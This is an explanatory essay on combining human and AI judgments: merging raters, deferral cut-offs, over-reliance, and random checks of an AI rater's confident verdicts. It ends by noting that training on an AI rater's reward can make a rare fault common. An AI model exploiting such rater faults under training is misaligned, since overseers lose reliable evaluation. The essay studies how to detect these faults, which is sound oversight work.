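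Developers can also choose the human-checked sample more carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when estimating how closely an AI rater's scores correlate with people's. Other AI models score every output, and developers draw 20 random samples of the outputs. People then label the sample in which the rater's correlation with the other models is closest to its correlation with them across all outputs. This took 32.5% fewer human labels than a random sample for the same accuracy. The method assumes that a sample that is typical for AI models is also typical for people, which may not hold where the models share a blind spot.

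### Merging raters without a criterion

All of these methods need some answers whose true quality is known. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for cases with several raters and no criterion at all. It estimates how reliable each rater is from the pattern of agreement between them:

1. Take the majority's verdict as a first guess at whether each answer is good.
2. Use these guesses to calculate how often each rater fails good answers and passes bad ones.
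3. Recalculate the chance that each answer is good, giving more weight to the raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

It may seem impossible to learn who is right without ever seeing a right answer. But suppose that each rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters who are right with probabilities a and b agree if both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

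2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, and three equations are enough to find three accuracies. If Ann and Bob agree on 74% of answers, Ann and Cat on 66%, and Bob and Cat on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so Ann is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Bob and 70% for Cat. (The equations would also fit if all three were wrong that often, so the method has to assume that raters are better than chance.)

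When Ann disagrees with both Bob and Cat, the three accuracies imply a 49% chance that Ann is right, assuming good and bad answers are equally common. The developer should therefore treat the answer as undecided, whereas a majority vote would accept Bob and Cat's verdict.

The method fails badly when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two versions of one AI model replace Bob and Cat, and both are right 70% of the time and always give the same verdict. They agree with each other on 100% of answers and with Ann on 66%. The equations then give the AI raters an accuracy of 100% and Ann one of 66%, so the method would overrule Ann, the best rater, whenever she disagreed with them. This example is extreme, but AI raters share many mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

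A bias shared by every rater is worse, because it causes no disagreement. Suppose three raters make only the mistake from the earlier example, passing the 100 answers in 1,000 that contain invented citations. They agree on everything, so the method rates each of them as perfect. If the developer then adds a fact-checker who catches all the invented citations, the method rates the fact-checker as 90% accurate and the others as perfect. Adding more raters with the same bias would strengthen this conclusion. The developer needs an expert to check at least some answers, as Li and Cai found for choosing between supervisors.

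### A test that can only raise a recommendation

Dutch schools combine a teacher's judgment with a test score. Pupils take a standardised test after their teacher provisionally recommends a track. The recommendation can go up if the test points to a higher track, but it doesn't go down if the test points to a lower one.

The rule used to be weak. According to Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck (2026), in *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, a report by the government's education agency, schools only had to reconsider the recommendation after a higher test result. Since the school year 2023–24 they have had to raise it, unless they can explain why that would not be in the pupil's interest. Schools responded quickly:

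| | Before the change | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a higher test result whose recommendation went up | Under 30% | 76% | 71% |
| All pupils whose recommendation went up | About 10% | 24% | 20% |

Taking the higher of the two scores would be a poor way to merge them if both were unbiased. With the numbers from the first example (errors of 1.0 for the person and 0.8 for the model, with a correlation of 0.3) and bell-shaped errors, the result is 0.43 too high on average. Its typical error is 0.91, compared with 0.8 for the model alone and 0.71 for the best weighted average. The rule makes sense if teachers tend to recommend too low, or if starting in too low a track does more harm than starting in too high a one. In August 2020, England gave pupils the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, though for different reasons.

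Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026), the Dutch education ministry, told parliament that the test placed about 28% of pupils above their provisional recommendation. Some of those pupils will have scored high by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain why 93% of pupils recommended for the most basic vocational track scored above it. Teachers and tests probably apply different standards at that level. Schools can also choose between several approved tests, and PO-Raad's *Themarapportage doorstroomtoets 2024* (2025), from the association of primary schools, found that the choice affects the recommendation a pupil gets from the test.

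Poorer pupils benefit more often. On the test, 38% of them scored above their provisional recommendation, compared with 14% of the best-off group. This gap shrinks or disappears among pupils with the same provisional recommendation, so it may not mean that teachers underrate poorer pupils. For example, among pupils recommended for the mixed class just below the top track, 14% of both groups reached the top level on the test. Poorer pupils start with lower recommendations and so have more room to move up, while a pupil already recommended for the top track cannot score above it. When pupils scored above their recommendation, schools raised it for 80% of the best-off pupils, compared with 71% of all pupils.

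Whether pupils end up in more suitable schools is still uncertain. In August 2026 the state secretary for education, Tielen (2026), answered questions in parliament about vocational schools' complaints that pupils were struggling after optimistic recommendations. The share of pupils who moved down after their first year had risen slightly, but by much less than the share with a raised recommendation. Tielen concluded that the rule seemed to be working for most pupils and decided to keep it. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the first pupils under the new rule reached their third year, when their track is clearer, only in autumn 2026.

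Older evidence may make the new rule look better than it is. *Doorstroom na een bijgesteld schooladvies* (2024), by the Dutch test developer Cito, followed pupils whose recommendation had been raised in earlier years. At that time, teachers could choose whose recommendation to raise, and they probably chose the pupils they thought most likely to succeed.

The rule also allows only upward revisions, so it can help only pupils whose recommendation was too low. Among pupils who started secondary school before the change, those from poorer families were the most likely to be above their recommended track by the third year, but also the most likely to be below it.

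A safety monitor that blocks an output if either a person or an AI rater objects is the same kind of rule. If the person misses 20% of harmful outputs, the AI rater misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. But if each also objects to 5% of harmless outputs, the monitor will block nearly 10% of those. The rule is worth using when missing a harmful output is much worse than blocking a harmless one.

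### Using human labels to steer AI labels

The methods so far merge scores that already exist. A developer can also use human labels to improve the AI labels as they are made. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on a large scale to train reward models. They started with 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, many with unreliable labels, and kept 26 million. In each of eight rounds, covering about a million pairs in total, they went through these steps:

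1. People carefully label a small "gold" set, and a group of language models labels a larger "silver" set.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
3. They search the unlabelled pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's mistakes, taking eight for each mistake and fewer where the reward model was right and confident.
4. The language models label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

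After the last round of human labelling, the researchers kept each remaining pair whose existing label agreed with the reward model and had the language models decide on the rest. They also trained a separate reward model on the human labels alone as a further check.

The best standard version, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, while an earlier model almost nine times as large averaged 73.8. When the researchers added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels had been wrong.

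Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the process removed to see what people contributed. Filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, at hardly any extra cost. The language models were weaker than today's, which Liu and colleagues give as a possible reason that AI labels alone did poorly.

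The value of the human labels depended heavily on how people produced them. In another comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is again small enough to be due to chance. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each question should contain. It reached 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, though they had to make the final decision themselves. However, annotators who consult an AI assistant may pick up the mistakes that AI raters share.

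## Which cases should go to a person, and what should the person see?

Having people judge every answer, with or without an AI assistant, is wasteful if an AI rater judges most of the easy ones correctly. With deferral, the AI rater decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

### When deferral improves accuracy

Deferral changes the verdict only on the cases that the model passes on, so:

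accuracy with deferral = model's overall accuracy + share passed on × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those cases)

People can be less accurate than the model overall and still improve the result, as long as they are more accurate on the cases they receive. Sending them the cases where the model has low confidence doesn't guarantee this, because some cases are hard for people too. Suppose a model rating two answers has a 60% chance of being right about the first and an 80% chance for the second, while a person has a 55% chance for the first and 95% for the second. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send the first answer to the person and leave the second to the model, even though the person is more accurate only on the second.

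Learning-to-defer methods try to avoid this by training a model to predict whether the person or the statistical model is more likely to be right about each case. They would send the second answer to a person. But they need many past cases with human judgments and known correct answers, while a simple confidence cut-off needs only enough cases to set it.

### A test on 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a confidence cut-off at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

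The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

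The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online, who worked without AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI rater.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater only 60.5%. People also found these sentences harder, but their accuracy fell much less. Leaving the 280 sentences to them gives:

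87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

The gain is small because the AI rater still decided 85% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the gain on. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also improved on the AI rater.

### Show the evidence and hide the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences it had passed on. They divided raters into ten groups. One worked alone, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. These are the individual raters' results on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

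| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the others.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them, meaning they did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this. Showing raters only a verdict and its confidence also caused over-reliance, while showing a verdict alone had no statistically clear effect.

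Raters can adopt a verdict without checking the sentence themselves. This can be sensible if the AI is nearly always right, but the sentences deferred to raters are ones it gets wrong two times in five. Based on the figures in the table, showing raters the full reasoning and verdicts helps them only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. On sentences where the AI is confident, the same display would probably make raters much more accurate, but the AI alone would be more accurate than they are. Quotes leave raters to reach their own conclusion and can be useful even when the AI has misread them.

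Telling raters that the output could be misleading did not stop the over-reliance. Neither did a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. Another group, which saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, was right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters. They may have ignored the outputs because there was so much to read.

The benefit of showing quotes is less certain than it appears in the table. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, but the researchers tested nine forms of help, so the chance that at least one would do this well or badly by luck could be around 20%.

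In a follow-up round, more people judged each sentence with the help of quotes. Their majority vote was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy with deferral from 89.3% to 91.3%. But many of these people had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A third wave supports this explanation. Unaided individuals got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Quotes barely improved deferral to their majority vote, which reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Some of the weaker raters may also have left.

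Jain and colleagues point out that most learning-to-defer methods treat people's skill as fixed. Instead of assuming this, a developer should keep giving raters some cases without help, and drop the help if it no longer improves on their unaided work.

### Why good advice often fails to help

The gain at Google DeepMind is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

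*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

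Part of the loss comes from comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores, which tends to be too high by chance. If people, AI and the combination were all equally good, and each average came from 50 separate measurements, the combination would still look about 0.08 standard deviations worse, which is too little to explain the results.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined why advice can fail even with experts. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely each condition was. Accuracy was measured against the assessments of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The advice improved their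 accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, thinks it is probably harmless and puts the chance at 20%. The AI, reacting to the same shadow, puts it at 50%:

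- If the AI's estimate were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the radiologist should move to 50%.
- If the AI has noticed nothing that the radiologist hasn't already considered, the radiologist should stay at 20%.
- A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI about a quarter of its proper weight, roughly as those in the experiment did, moves to 26%.

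Giving the AI too little weight limits the error here, but the radiologist still revises their judgment in the wrong direction. When the AI has detected something new, the same habit makes the radiologist revise too little. Simply telling people to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore correct some errors and worsen others.

The radiologists did have something to add, because they were more accurate when they saw the patient's medical history, which the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would assign most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half of the cases. The AI in this experiment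 was an image classifier from 2019, so these shares may not hold for newer systems or ones that can read medical histories.

### When people choose what to override

Deferral uses the model to select which cases people decide, but in many workplaces people see the model's recommendation on every case and choose when to overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and judges overruled it in 18% of cases. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime.

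Some judges release more people than others, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by overruling it at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the rest and for similar-looking defendants, but seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

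To improve on a model, people therefore need both extra information and the ability to tell when it matters. The DeepMind raters did not have to judge this, because the confidence cut-off had already selected sentences on which they were better. A developer who lets raters overrule an AI rater freely should score each rater's overrides against expert-checked answers, and let only those who improve on the AI keep overruling it.

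### Following a wrong model and ignoring a right one

Teachers can also trust a wrong AI too much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was either 8 or 2, and teachers could work it out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly told teachers that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

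When the proposed mark was three points too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. Both groups corrected only about half of the error, so the proposed mark itself had a bigger effect than its supposed author. The gap between the groups was about 14% before statistical adjustment and 22% after it. An adjustment shouldn't matter that much in a large randomised experiment, so the smaller figure may be more reliable. When the proposed mark was too high, its supposed author made no clear difference.

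People can also ignore a model that is right, which is called under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than the human alternative. Under the old rule, Dutch teachers raised fewer than 30% of recommendations after a higher test result. This may have been under-reliance too, although some of those refusals may have been right.

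According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments may help get a useful model accepted, but it also lets people make the forecasts worse, as most of the bail judges did.

People may also under-rely on an algorithm to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which following an algorithm suggests that a worker has little skill, so workers overrule it even when their own information is worse than the algorithm's.

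Fear of blame can instead push people to follow recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency raised the share of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges can point to the recommendation if a released defendant later commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. If an employer criticises raters whenever they disagree with the AI, the raters may start agreeing with it even when it is wrong.

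Experts sometimes hardly react to a model's score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other, yet showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers' weak response protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but it also suggests that the officers made little use of the scores. Without an agreed criterion for a good admission decision, we can't tell whether they should have used them more.

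People can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score if it had been miscalculated, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. But they also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to step in when the recommendation was least accurate. The hotline workers had other information about the family, which may have helped them notice the errors.

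### When the AI is confidently wrong

Deferral can't correct an error that the AI rater makes with high confidence, because no person sees the case. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences it passed to people and 125 were among the sentences it kept. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Raising the cut-off would have let people see more of the mistakes, but they would also have had to judge many sentences on which the AI rater was more accurate than they were.

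How much deferral helps depends heavily on where the mistakes fall. Suppose that two AI raters each judge 1,000 answers and get 120 wrong. Each passes on the 150 answers it is least sure about, and people get 30 of those wrong:

| | First AI rater | Second AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes on the 850 answers it keeps | 60 | 100 |
| AI's mistakes on the 150 answers it passes on | 60 | 20 |
| People's mistakes on those 150 | 30 | 30 |
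| Total mistakes with deferral | 90 | 130 |
| Accuracy with deferral | 91% | 87% |

Both raters are 88% accurate alone, but deferring to people improves the first and makes the second worse. The second rater's confidence poorly predicts its accuracy, so it hands people answers that it would have judged better than they do.

Even when an AI rater is well calibrated overall, a confidence cut-off can miss every error of one kind. Suppose the rater reports 95% confidence in its verdict on each of 800 answers, and 760 of the verdicts are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But the 40 wrong verdicts could be on the only 40 answers with invented citations, all of which it accepted. If only verdicts with less than 95% confidence go to a person, none of those 40 answers would be reviewed.

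Measuring confidence by repetition, as Jain and colleagues did, can miss consistent mistakes. An AI rater that makes the same mistake in all 50 attempts has a confidence of 100%. Asking a second AI rater helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and AI raters often share mistakes.

### Checking confident cases at random

To find these mistakes, a developer can send people a random sample of the cases that the AI rater was confident about. Every confident case then has some chance of a human check, including kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of. If a share q of the confident cases has a certain fault, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one is:

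1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Rare faults need much larger samples:

| Share of confident cases with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The checker also has to notice the fault. If people catch only 60% of the invented citations, the number of checks in the first row rises from 59 to 99. One example also rarely reveals a pattern, and a developer would have to check 200 cases to get about ten examples of a fault that affects 5% of them.

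Most disagreements in such a sample may be the checkers' own mistakes. Suppose the AI rater approved all 200 answers, but 10 of them contain invented citations. Checkers who catch 60% of the invented citations and wrongly reject 10% of the good answers will disagree with the AI rater 25 times, but the AI rater will be wrong in only 6 of those cases. An expert should therefore settle the 25 disagreements before anyone changes the AI rater, and also look at a few of the agreements, since the other 4 answers with invented citations are among them.

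Checkers should not see the AI rater's verdict or confidence, for the same reason that other raters should not. The developer should also mix the confident cases with uncertain ones. Otherwise, checkers may guess that the AI rater is probably right and look less carefully.

Once the checks reveal a pattern, the developer can send every answer of that kind to a person, regardless of confidence, at least until the AI rater improves. The sample also shows how accurate people and the AI rater are at each level of confidence, which helps the developer set a better cut-off. In the DeepMind data, checking 5% of the confident sentences would have given people about 82 sentences to judge on top of the 280, including about six of the AI rater's 125 confident mistakes.

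The bail study shows why the random choice matters. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime, so researchers can't directly check whether the algorithm was right to recommend release. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned judges almost at random and some judges released nearly everyone. A developer can instead build random checks into the system from the start.

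A small check can make results look more reliable than they are. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents screened 15,495 records and extracted the results of the papers they accepted. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different model family checked more. A sample of 30 has a 21% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of papers. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were small and that different AI models may make similar mistakes. If the agents wrongly rejected a study early on, it would never reach the later stages, where someone might have noticed the error.

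If the AI rater's verdicts are used as a training reward, the checks have to continue throughout training, because training can make a rare fault common. If a fault affects 0.1% of confident cases, 60 checks have a 6% chance of including an example. If training raises the share to 5%, that chance rises to 95%.
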